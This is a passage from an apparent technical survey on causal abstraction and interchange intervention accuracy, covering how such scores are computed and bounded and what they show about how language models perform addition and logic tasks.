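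### The three choices behind a score

An exact transformation either holds or does not. Geiger and colleagues define a graded version, approximate abstraction, which requires three choices:

- a similarity measure, which compares the network's translated state with the summary's state
- a probability distribution over interventions
- a statistic, such as the average or the worst case, which turns all the comparisons into one number

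In the notation used for exact transformations, the score is:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

Sim is the similarity measure, P is the distribution and 𝕊 is the statistic. Someone who wants a yes-or-no answer can set a cutoff, η, and call the summary an η-approximate abstraction if the score is above it.

IIA is the special case in which Sim is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and 𝕊 is the average. This definition doesn't specify the distribution over swaps. If the distribution includes only swaps in which the base and the source are the same input, IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy.

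Geiger and colleagues give an example that shows how much the choices matter. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the summary does the same after rounding every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the low-level model returns 42, which rounds down to 40, but the summary adds 10 and 20 and returns 30. The summary is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits. Geiger and colleagues report an average error of 4.5, and other choices give quite different figures:

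| Last digits of both inputs | Exactly right | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 55% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 9 | 0% | 10 | 10 |

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed an earlier definition in 2019 that uses the worst case. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, it takes the maximum distance between the two models and has no distribution over interventions. A small maximum is a strong guarantee because it holds for every allowed intervention, however rare.

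A worst-case score is of little use with IIA's similarity measure, since one failed swap reduces it to 0. It needs a graded measure, such as how far the network's answer is from the predicted number. The worst case is also hard to establish for a large model, because a random sample gives only a lower bound on the worst error. Méloux and colleagues average the errors in their Causal Abstraction Error partly because an average is easier to estimate by sampling.

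In a trained network, the choice of distribution can decide whether a summary looks excellent or poor. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, trained a network with 512 units in its second hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits. He then built smaller networks that kept some of these units and treated each as a summary of the original. A test took some of the retained values from another image, made the corresponding change in both networks, and checked whether they named the same digit. The table shows the scores for networks that kept 256 units:

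| How the smaller network was built | Each value swapped with probability 10% | Each value swapped with probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Merging units with learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keeping the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Keeping random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

Both columns use the same smaller networks and differ only in how many values are swapped at a time. A 10% chance of swapping each value replaces about 26 values, and a 50% chance replaces about 128.

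The similarity measure mattered too, but only for severe swaps. With a 50% chance, one comparison gave 67.4% when Asiaee counted matching digits and 57.8% when he compared the networks' probabilities. With a chance of 20% or less, he found no statistically detectable difference between the measures.

### Why a high average may not carry over

Failures may be concentrated in rare inputs. Suppose 0.5% of an adder's inputs have their numbers written as words, and a swap fails if either of its two inputs is one of these and succeeds otherwise. The IIA is then 0.995 × 0.995, or about 99%. In a dataset where half of the inputs are written as words, the IIA would be 25% for the same network and summary.

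If no pair of inputs is more than *c* times as likely in the new setting as in the test, the failure rate in the new setting is at most *c* times the tested rate. For example, if the share of inputs written as words rises from 0.5% to 2%, pairs in which both are written as words become 16 times as likely. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 16%, while the true rate is 4%. If the share rises to half, these pairs become 10,000 times as likely, and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%. The experimenter also has to know how the new inputs differ from the old ones to use the bound.

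A high-level summary can score well when an experimenter swaps one variable at a time and still score badly when they swap several at once. For example, the adder with a spare copy of its digits scores 100% on swaps of S or W alone, but only about 21% on random digits when both are swapped.

The overall score for this adder depends on the mix of swaps. If a third of the swaps change S, a third change W and a third change both, the IIA is 74%. If every possible swap has equal weight, the IIA is 21%, because the billion double swaps far outnumber the two million single swaps. Double swaps also dominate in the task with two pairs of shapes, where they make up more than 97% of all possible interventions. Reporting single and double swaps separately avoids this dependence on the mix.

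### Guarantees for other distributions

Some recent theory tries to guarantee that a match survives a change in the inputs. The strictest version is Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformation, which requires the match to hold for every distribution of background conditions. Nobody can check this requirement from data alone.

Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, set a more modest goal. They consider all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance (a measure closely related to the Earth Mover's Distance) of those seen in the data. They look for the translation between the two models that has the smallest worst-case error over this set. They report guarantees on that error and guidance on how large to make the set, both for Gaussian noise and for distributions estimated from samples.

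These guarantees require each variable to be a function of its parents plus its own noise, the noise terms to be independent, and the translation to be linear. The words in a sentence depend on each other, so the inputs of a language model do not meet these conditions. Felekis and colleagues also take the worst case only over distributions of background conditions. They still average over interventions, so a rare but serious failure under one intervention can disappear in the average.

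Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, prove a guarantee for exact matches. It covers systems in which many low-level variables affect each other only through a smaller number of hidden factors, each fully determined by low-level variables. If the causal graph has no loops, a model of the factors alone is a uniform transformation of the system, so the match does not depend on the distribution of background conditions. The guarantee could apply to a network whose neurons affect each other only through a few factors, but it does not bound the error of a summary that scores 70%. Nor does it turn a language model's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) into a limit on how often the summary will fail elsewhere.

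### How many pairs to test

Even for a fixed distribution, a small sample can miss rare failures. If a fraction *p* of pairs fail, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* random pairs is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1% of pairs fail, a random sample of 299 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one failure, but a sample of 30 has only a 26% chance. If one pair in 10,000 fails, a 95% chance of seeing a failure requires about 30,000 pairs. Conversely, an experimenter who tests 300 random pairs and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

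Méloux and colleagues checked how the required number grows as a summary gets larger. They used Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into the exact weights of a transformer, to build networks that rank the tokens in lists of 2 to 15 tokens. They compared the correct summary with a false one that differed in a single case. When the first token was the smallest in the list, the false summary gave it the highest rank instead of the lowest.

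When the tokens in a list are all different and in random order, this case occurs on average once in every ℓ lists, where ℓ is the length of the list. Méloux and colleagues calculated that detecting the error with 95% probability should take about 2.5ℓ interventions, and their measurements closely matched this estimate. Seeing at least one such case with the same probability takes slightly more interventions for long lists, such as 44 for a list of 15. They conclude that the number of interventions depends on how rare the failure is, not on the depth or width of the network, although each intervention takes more computation in a larger network.

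This result is encouraging, but the compiled networks match the correct summary exactly, so a single failure is enough to rule out a false one. Comparing two imperfect summaries is much harder. If one fails on 30% of swaps and another on 31%, detecting the difference with separate random samples would take about 33,000 pairs for each summary, at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power.

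An experimenter can often compare two summaries better by choosing the input pairs. If both summaries' variables are mapped to the same part of the network, one swap tests both, and only swaps for which they predict different outputs can favour one over the other. Finding those swaps takes little compute because it requires running only the summaries. The results can show which summary is better where the two disagree, but they should not go into the overall IIA without reweighting.

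### Intervals for tests that stop early or adapt

A score from a sample should come with a confidence interval. For independent swaps that each score between 0 and 1, a standard interval is the average plus or minus:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true average. With δ = 5% and 1,000 swaps, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

This interval is valid only if the experimenter fixes the number of swaps in advance. In practice, people check the results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough. If they check an ordinary 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value rises from 5% to about 19%.

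Asiaee's remedy is to use confidence sequences, which are sets of intervals designed to contain the true average at every sample size at once with 95% probability. One construction divides the 5% among all possible stopping points by replacing δ with:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These values add up to δ over all *n*, so the experimenter can stop the test at any time, but the margin after 1,000 swaps is 9.5 points instead of 4.3.

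Another construction usually gives a narrower interval. For each possible value of the true average, a hypothetical gambler bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the chance that the gambler's stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, so the interval excludes every value for which the stake has grown that much. This works especially well when the results vary little, as they do when almost every swap succeeds. For the merged network in the digit experiment, which scored 98.4%, Asiaee needed 93 swaps to establish a score of at least 90% this way, compared with 1,219 using the simpler sequence.

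The choice of interval can also decide whether a difference between two summaries counts as established. When Asiaee tested two networks on the same severe swaps, the one that merged units scored an estimated 3.3 points higher than the one that kept random units. The simpler construction gave a margin of error of 6.7 points, so its interval includes zero and the networks may not differ. The betting construction reduced the margin to 1.6 points, which is small enough to exclude zero.

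The experimenter can also adapt the testing to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. The raw average would then exaggerate the failure rate, so Asiaee weights each result by the swap's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the adaptive procedure. Suppose swaps always fail for 1% of source inputs and succeed for the rest. If the experimenter draws 70% of sources as usual and takes the other 30% from the failing group, about 307 of 1,000 swaps will fail. Each failure gets a weight of 0.033 and each success a weight of 1.43, so the estimated failure rate returns to 1%. The interval remains valid only if the experimenter still draws the base inputs at random and decides how to choose each swap before seeing its result.

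Choosing swaps based on past failures did not make the tests faster on average. Over five runs, this method took a median of 118 swaps to show that one summary scored below 70%, while random swaps took 88. To show that another scored at least 90%, it took 3,800, compared with 1,217 for random swaps. Its advantage is that people can look for failures and still report a valid score for the original distribution.

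The guarantee also covers only a single score chosen in advance. An experimenter who tries 320 combinations of layer and token position and reports the best one, without scoring it again on new pairs, has to account for all 320 attempts. One way is to divide δ by 320, which widens the fixed-sample margin at 1,000 swaps from 4.3 points to 6.9.

An interval from 68% to 72% describes the average result for the chosen distribution of swaps, alignment and similarity measure. If the experimenter drew all the pairs from 100 test sentences, the interval applies to those sentences, not to the language in general. It could be just as narrow for a summary that fails at random, one that fails on a particular group of inputs, or one whose alignment map performs the computation itself. Asiaee likewise says that his method estimates a causal quantity reliably but does not establish that the summary captures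 the causal structure of interest.

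## Testing one variable that stands for many heuristics

The obvious summary of a language model that adds two numbers is that it computes the sum. Swaps can confirm this summary even if the model contains only partial rules. In that case, the sum is an aggregate variable, and a successful swap shows only that the rules together behave as a single number would.

### The evidence for many heuristics

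In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on another prompt. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the middle and late MLPs produce the answer.

Keeping these components and replacing the activations of all the others with their averages gave a score of 0.96, where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with every component averaged. The score compares the logit of the right answer (the model's output for that answer before conversion to a probability) with the highest logit of any answer, so 0.96 does not mean that the reduced model answered 96% of prompts correctly.

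The researchers then ranked individual neurons in the same way. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for good performance on any one operation. To classify these neurons, they first looked at activation patterns by eye and wrote down the rules they saw, such as "the result is between 150 and 180" or "the first number is even". A program then compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts each rule covers, and assigned the rule if the overlap exceeded 60%. For rules about the result, the program also weighted activations by how much the neuron raised the right answer's logit.

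At least one rule fitted 91% of the top neurons. The rules came from looking at such neurons, so this figure shows that the patterns are common, but not that they are the best description.

Two experiments tested whether the rules matter. In the first, removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts that type covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. In the second, the researchers removed the neurons that best fitted the rules for a given prompt. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons that fitted other rules. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer this way brought accuracy close to zero, even at early checkpoints.

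*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) looked for important neurons separately in plain arithmetic, word problems and Python code, using three Llama models. The highest-ranked neurons overlapped across formats, and the shared ones accounted for most of the late MLPs' contribution. But in Llama-3-8B, 54% of the shared neurons were assigned the same types of rule in all three formats for addition, and only 20% for multiplication.

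### Fifty-eight from two groups of votes

Suppose a model has just two groups of neurons. On the prompt 26 + 32, the first group raises the logits of answers in the 50s, and the second raises the logits of answers ending in 8. Only 58 is raised by both, so the model answers 58. On the source prompt, 61 + 13, the first group raises the logits of answers in the 70s and the second raises those of answers ending in 4, so the model answers 74.

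An experimenter can swap both groups or only one:

| Groups swapped | Output | One-variable summary | Two-variable summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| First only | 78 | No prediction | 78 |
| Second only | 54 | No prediction | 54 |

In the one-variable summary, the variable S stands for the sum and covers both groups. Its interchange interventions take all of S from one source, so they never produce the last two rows. The two-variable summary has one variable for the decade of the answer and another for its last digit, and it predicts all three outputs.

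One could keep the one-variable summary by reading S from the decade and the last digit, so that the mixed state in the second row counts as S = 78, but this rule already contains the two-variable summary. The rule may also be wrong in a language model, because the votes on a prompt can depend on the two numbers as well as on their sum. A mixed state may therefore differ from the state that any real sum of 78 produces.

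### Digit groups in real models

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) ran almost this experiment on three-digit sums. They looked for MLP neurons whose activations distinguish between the digits being added in one column, and grouped them into units, tens and hundreds. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source, replacing only the units group's activations with those from the source should give 573.

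The table shows how often the swap produced exactly the predicted answer across 200 pairs of additions without carries. A patch with no effect would score 0%, because the base and source answers differed in every digit.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |

These scores are well above chance, given the hundreds of possible answers, but far from perfect. They are also probably somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of seven cutoffs for admitting neurons to a group.

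In one of the failed tests, the researchers swapped the units group in Llama 3 8B. The base's answer lost 79 percentage points of probability, the predicted answer gained 31, and the answer with both its units and tens from the source gained 11. About 30 points went to answers with at least one digit that matched neither prompt. The units group therefore seems to carry some information about the tens, and swapping it also disturbs the computation in ways that no digit-by-digit summary predicts.

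Two versions of the digit summary handle carries differently. In the first, each group promotes one digit of the finished answer, so the tens group already includes any carry. In the second, the units group adds its column as people do on paper and passes any carry to the tens group. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 347 + 415 = 762 as the source, swapping in the source's units group should give 572 in the first version and 582 in the second. Baeumel and colleagues found that the swap raised the probability of answers like 572 much more than that of answers like 582.

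The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They suspect that swaps in Llama that seemed to move a carry variable actually moved the tens digit of the answer, because the two were perfectly correlated in their test pairs.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are fragments of these digit groups. For example, a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 responds to a hundreds digit of 9, and they found such a neuron in the hundreds group. They checked only the highest-scoring neurons, and only by eye. Their account is compatible with the bag of heuristics, because a collection of partial rules can have an orderly structure.

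The groups are also much larger than the earlier ones. About 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of the three digit groups, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed 1.5%. A neuron can distinguish between digits without having much effect on the answer, so many members of these groups may be unnecessary.

### Addition on circles

Another account describes addition with periodic features. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number *a* approximately as:

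$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle, at a position that repeats every $T$ steps. The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry adds a straight line, which makes the shape a kind of helix. The matrix $C$ turns these nine numbers into activations.

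Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so 26 lies at 216° (after two full turns) and 32 lies at 72° (after three). The angles add up to 288°, which is the position of every number ending in 8. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°, and the same addition gives 208.8°, the position of 58.

The result on each circle can be thought of as votes for nearby answers. Suppose each circle gives a candidate the cosine of its angular distance from 58, and the model adds up the results with equal weights:

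| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 57 or 59 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 48 or 68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 158 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The short periods separate 58 from its neighbours, and the long one separates it from 48 and 68. No circle in the table can separate 58 from 158, because every period divides 100.

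To test the helix in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then used only the fitted helix to restore the original number at that position. This raised the original answer's logit by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they restored the actual activations and 6.1 when they kept only the nine directions with the most variation. The fit therefore captures most of what the model uses at that position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs read the answer from it.

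Kantamneni and Tegmark found good evidence for an aggregate, but they could not isolate how the MLPs combine two helices into one. They also say that a model may use this method together with others, and that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came closer to describing that step in Llama-3.1-8B. They used DAS to find a subspace for the result of an addition, then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to it. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, passed their threshold. Zeroing these neurons lowered addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other MLP neurons lowered it only to 86%.

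The 28 neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The period-2 cluster has two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. Removing them moved probability from the right answer to its immediate neighbours. In the table, leaving out the period-2 circle likewise reduces the gap between 58 and its neighbours from 2.88 to 0.88.

A neuron that responds to odd sums also follows a rule in Nikankin and colleagues' classification, so the periodic and heuristic accounts partly describe the same neurons. The two accounts differ more on how well the rules fit together. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism an unordered combination of rules, whereas the clusters resemble a number system with several bases.

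*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts the earlier studies into algorithmic and heuristic evidence and tries to connect the two in a layer-by-layer account of LLaMA-3-8B. Models may not all add the same way. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic structure is widespread, but that models that learn to add single-token numbers can use several strategies, and that their representations vary with the training algorithm.

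### What a pass certifies

For plain addition, "it computes the sum" is a trivial model, like the full-sum summary that scored 100% at every layer of GPT-2 small. A successful swap therefore reveals little about how the network reached the answer.

The same problem affects a result from Naganna and colleagues. They took arithmetic problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that the failures came from different states of the same circuit. But both runs had the same numbers, so the copied activations may already have contained the answer. The result shows that these neurons can determine the output, but not that the failed run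 would have used them to compute the answer.

A better test needs a task in which later layers use the sum to compute something else. Feucht and colleagues used questions such as "what month is six months after August?" A model could compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. If that summary is correct, swapping in the sum from the prompt "6 + 8 =" should make the model answer "February" to any question of this form.

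At layer 18, the swap gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it did so about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly. If the months were equally common, a patch with no effect would match about one prediction in 12. In the other direction, swapping from "six months after August" into an addition made the model output 14, which is 8 + 6. Swapping from questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers, so the subspace carries the sum rather than the month.

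This is good evidence that later layers use the sum as one variable, because DAS learned the subspaces on each task separately. It is much harder for a search alone to produce an effect on a different task than on its training task.

Swapping the whole sum does not show how the model formed it. In the example with two groups, a third group could hold 74 directly as a memorised fact, and swapping everything would give the same output. To study how the sum is formed, an experimenter has to intervene on the quantities being added. Before the MLP in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, which suggests that this MLP combines the two. The 28 neurons inside it partly explain how.

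Passing the test also provides little evidence about inputs on which the heuristics disagree. Suppose that on 29 + 32 the first group misses the carry and promotes answers in the 50s, while the second correctly promotes answers ending in 1. The model answers 51. Swapping both groups into another prompt also gives 51, although the summary predicts 61. A test on random prompts would occasionally include this failure, but Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only prompts that the model answered correctly. That filter makes the mechanism easier to find, but it removes the inputs on which a bag of heuristics and a correct addition algorithm would differ.

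### Why one neuron can seem not to matter

Many votes for the same answer also distort tests of single components. Suppose the first group has 20 neurons, and each adds 0.5 to the logit of every answer in the decade it favours. On 26 + 32, all 20 favour the 50s, so 58 leads 78 by 10. Each neuron swapped from 61 + 13 takes 0.5 from 58 and gives 0.5 to 78:

| Neurons swapped | Lead of 58 over 78 | Top answer |
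|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 58 |
| 1 | 9 | 58 |
| 10 | 0 | Tie |
| 11 | −1 | 78 |
| 20 | −10 | 78 |

The 20 neurons together determine the decade, but swapping any one of them alone gives an IIA of 0%. It also barely changes the probability of 58, because the odds fall only from about 22,000 to 1 to about 8,100 to 1. The neuron's contribution is visible in the log-odds, which fall by 1, or a tenth of the lead.

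The eleventh neuron appears decisive only because ten others have already changed, and any of the 20 could be the eleventh. A component's score thus depends on what else the experimenter has swapped, and a ranking built from single swaps can miss components that matter only together.

Redundancy can also make an incomplete group look complete. A search that finds only 11 of the 20 neurons gets an IIA of 100%, even though the other nine still promote the base's decade. Swapping the 11 moves the log-odds lead by 11, while swapping all 20 moves it by 20. The nine missing neurons could determine the answer on prompts where the lead is smaller.

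The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues show this effect in real models. Removing one type of heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, to about 66%. They say accuracy did not fall further because some neurons do not respond to every prompt their rule covers, and because other types of heuristic still support the right answer. The average drop therefore doesn't mean that each type contributes 29 points of accuracy.

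One remedy is to swap increasingly large sets of neurons, adding them in several random orders, and plot the change in log-odds. If the neurons contribute independently, the line will be roughly straight. A sharp bend suggests that some of them interact or compensate for each other. The result still depends on the rest of the prompt, so the plot should include both easy sums and sums for which the model's log-odds are close to zero.

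### Predicting where the answer will be wrong

On one view, an aggregate variable with the right effects is a true description at its own level. The total in Beckers and Halpern's voting example is real in the same way, even though 99 separate decisions produced it. If two models add by different strategies but use the sum in the same way, "it computes the sum" also describes something they share that a list of neurons would leave out.

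On the opposing view, a summary that hides the heuristics misleads people about when the model will fail. Someone who hears that a model computes the sum will expect it to be about equally reliable on all pairs of numbers, but it will be less reliable on pairs where the heuristics are weak or disagree.

We can compare these views by what they predict for inputs and interventions outside the original test. The aggregate does well on the months task. Feucht and colleagues took the internal state from questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", and swapped it into an addition problem. The model then gave the right sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. The aggregate helps locate the failure, because the model had often added correctly and then converted the sum to the wrong month.

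But in the same swaps, inserting 14 into an addition also raised the probability of 114, sometimes above that of 14, which the one-variable summary does not predict. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs a hundreds digit for months. The effect fits the periodic account, because 14 and 114 fall at the same point on any circle whose period divides 100.

Errors in long additions also call for more detail. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model often missed a digit by one. They propose that it estimates the carry into each column as a continuous quantity:

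$$\Phi = \sum_{j} \frac{r_j}{10^j}$$

Here $r_j$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. The true carry is Φ rounded down. If the next three columns add up to 9, 9 and 7, and all later columns add up to 0, then Φ is 0.997 and the carry is 0. Slightly overestimating Φ would give a carry of 1 instead.

Suppose the model's estimate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model will then get the carry wrong about 48% of the time when Φ is 0.997, but almost never when Φ is 0.497. Over random sums, only about 4% of carries would be wrong, so "it computes the sum" would score well on average without showing that the errors cluster near whole numbers. Wen and colleagues report that the model's actual errors follow this pattern. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes related work by Štefánik and colleagues, who could predict accuracy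 from how closely the output representation follows sine waves.

Knowing the heuristics does not guarantee good predictions either. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones and found more relevant heuristic neurons for the wrong ones, the opposite of what they expected. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower when the model answered wrongly, so the result depended on how strongly the neurons supported that answer rather than on how many did.

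The most direct test of prediction is by Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They asked whether a variable found on familiar inputs can predict which unfamiliar inputs a model will get right. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Find a subspace for the variable, using DAS on familiar inputs.
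2. Run the model on a new input and record the value in that subspace.
3. Swap the value into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly.
4. Check how often the output is the one the summary gives for that value. The more often it is, the more likely the model's answer to the new input is to be correct.

They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks and changed each in two ways that should not matter, such as translating the names or adding spelling mistakes. Counterfactual simulation predicted correctness best in eight of the ten new settings. When the price task used another currency, counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.86, while the model's own confidence reached 0.63 at best. On the name task in another language, the figures were above 0.99 and 0.77.

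These results support the first view, because a few high-level variables predicted success without any account of the neurons behind them. They also show its limits. The method predicted success no better than the model's own confidence on familiar multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where the summary covered only how a model picks an option. The method also requires running the model on each new input, so it can flag an answer as doubtful but does not show which kinds of input will cause errors.

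Subspaces with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, until IIA approached 100%. Some subspaces in early layers had a very high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the variables in these subspaces easily, whether or not its final answer is right. They therefore recommend choosing between subspaces with similar IIAs by how well each predicts correctness.

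None of their tasks is addition, and an aggregate sum could be a hard case for the method. If the heuristics on 29 + 32 all strongly favor 51, swapping that value into other runs will give 51 every time. A check that uses the model's own answer as the target will then wrongly predict success. If the heuristics are split between 51 and 61, the result should vary with the base, and the check can detect the problem. An experimenter could compare three predictors of errors on sums held out of the search: the stability of the aggregate under swaps, the strength of the votes within each digit group, and the distance of each carry from a whole number. If adding the last two doesn't improve on the first alone, the one-variable summary is detailed enough for predicting errors on those sums.

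## Dividing the inputs among several causal models

A summary that fails on some inputs may still describe the others well, so a researcher can limit it to those and use a different summary for the rest. Pîslar and colleagues call the result a combined model. It joins several summaries that have the same inputs and outputs, and assigns each input to exactly one of them. On each input, only the assigned summary's variables have values.

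One of their examples describes a network that adds three numbers from 1 to 10 and changes its method with the size of X:

| Inputs | Active variable | Output |
|---|---|---|
| X from 1 to 3 | P = X + Y | P + Z |
| X from 4 to 6 | Q = Y + Z | X + Q |
| X from 7 to 10 | R = X + Y + Z | R |

The last row is a trivial model, so the account says nothing about how the network handles those inputs. Pîslar and colleagues measure how much a combined model claims by its strength:

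$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Here 400 of the 1,000 inputs have X above 6, so the strength is 60%. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives an IIA of 100% but a strength of zero, while assigning every input to "X + Y first" gives a strength of 100% but usually a lower IIA. Pîslar and colleagues therefore set a minimum IIA and look for the strongest combined model that reaches it.

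### From pairs of inputs to groups

They first use DAS to find a separate subspace for each candidate summary. Then they draw a graph for each summary, with a point for every input. The line between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeds in one, and 0 if it fails in both. The average weight over all pairs is the IIA. A greedy procedure then assigns the inputs:

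1. For each summary, sort the unassigned inputs by how well they swap with the others.
2. Add inputs to a group in that order, as long as the group's IIA stays at or above the minimum.
3. Find the summary with the largest group, assign those inputs to it, and remove them from every graph.
4. Repeat until no summary can take any more inputs. The trivial model gets the rest.

The procedure doesn't guarantee the largest possible groups, so a better search might find a stronger combined model at the same IIA.

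### Partial sums and logic in GPT-2 small

Pîslar and colleagues tested several summaries, each with a single intermediate variable, on the GPT-2 small model they had trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z. Up to layer 4, they could swap X, Y or Z separately. At layer 11, only the full sum still worked. Between those layers, every summary except the full sum was only partly accurate, and the best of these were X + Y and Z alone. X + Y did better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 reads the numbers in order and can attend to X but not Z when it processes Y.

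The full sum, the trivial model here, passed at every layer because a 256-dimensional subspace across all the token positions can carry all the information about the numbers that later layers use. A subspace that holds X and Y separately could also pass the test for X + Y, so the falling scores for X alone and Y alone are better evidence that GPT-2 has started to add.

At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than their parts did when the minimum IIA was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%.

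The second task was to evaluate short logical formulas, such as "not (not X and Y)". Each formula has three places where a negation may appear, a connective (AND or OR), and two truth values, which makes 64 possible inputs. GPT-2 could evaluate a formula from the inside out, or first move the outer negation inwards using De Morgan's laws. At layer 10, one combined model covered 88% of the inputs with an IIA of 100%. Depending on the input, its variable was either whether a negation stands directly before X or the value of X after applying both that negation and the outer one. A model using either variable alone covered less than half of the inputs.

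The 88% refers to 56 of the 64 inputs. If these form two groups of about equal size, the perfect score applies to swaps for only about 38% of the 4,032 ordered pairs of different inputs. The combined model makes no prediction for a swap between groups, because the variable that is active on the base input has no value on the source input.

The DAS searches for this task used 4,096 training pairs, which is as many pairs as 64 inputs can form. The graphs therefore probably contain many swaps used in training. The procedure also produces a list of inputs for each summary instead of a rule, so it gives no way to assign a new input to a summary.

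### Finding the inputs on which one summary holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, keep one summary and one alignment and look for the inputs on which they work. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Run every swap within a sample of inputs and connect two inputs if the swap succeeds in both directions. Then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
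4. Train a classifier to predict an input's group from its features, and apply it to new inputs.

The main weakness of the 2021 search for perfect subsets was that one failed swap could break up a group. Allowing 2% of the pairs to fail avoids this. The classifier in the fourth step provides the missing rule for new inputs.

### A missing variable

Li and colleagues first tried the method on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained on another logic task. The input has six tokens, and the answer depends on three comparisons:

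- **A** is true if the third and fifth tokens differ.
- **B** is true if the first and sixth tokens differ.
- **C** is true if the second and fourth tokens match.

The correct answer is "(A and B) or C". The researchers started with a summary whose only variable was the answer. DAS found a direction with an IIA of about 78% at one place before the final position. The swaps then divided the inputs into two groups, one where "A and B" was always false and one where it was always true.

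Both the groups and the score make sense if the direction carries only C. After a swap, the network then combines the base's "A and B" with the source's C, while the summary predicts the source's whole answer:

| "A and B" in the base and the source | Swaps that succeed |
|---|---|
| False in both | 100% |
| True in both | 100% |
| Different | 50% (those with C true in the source) |

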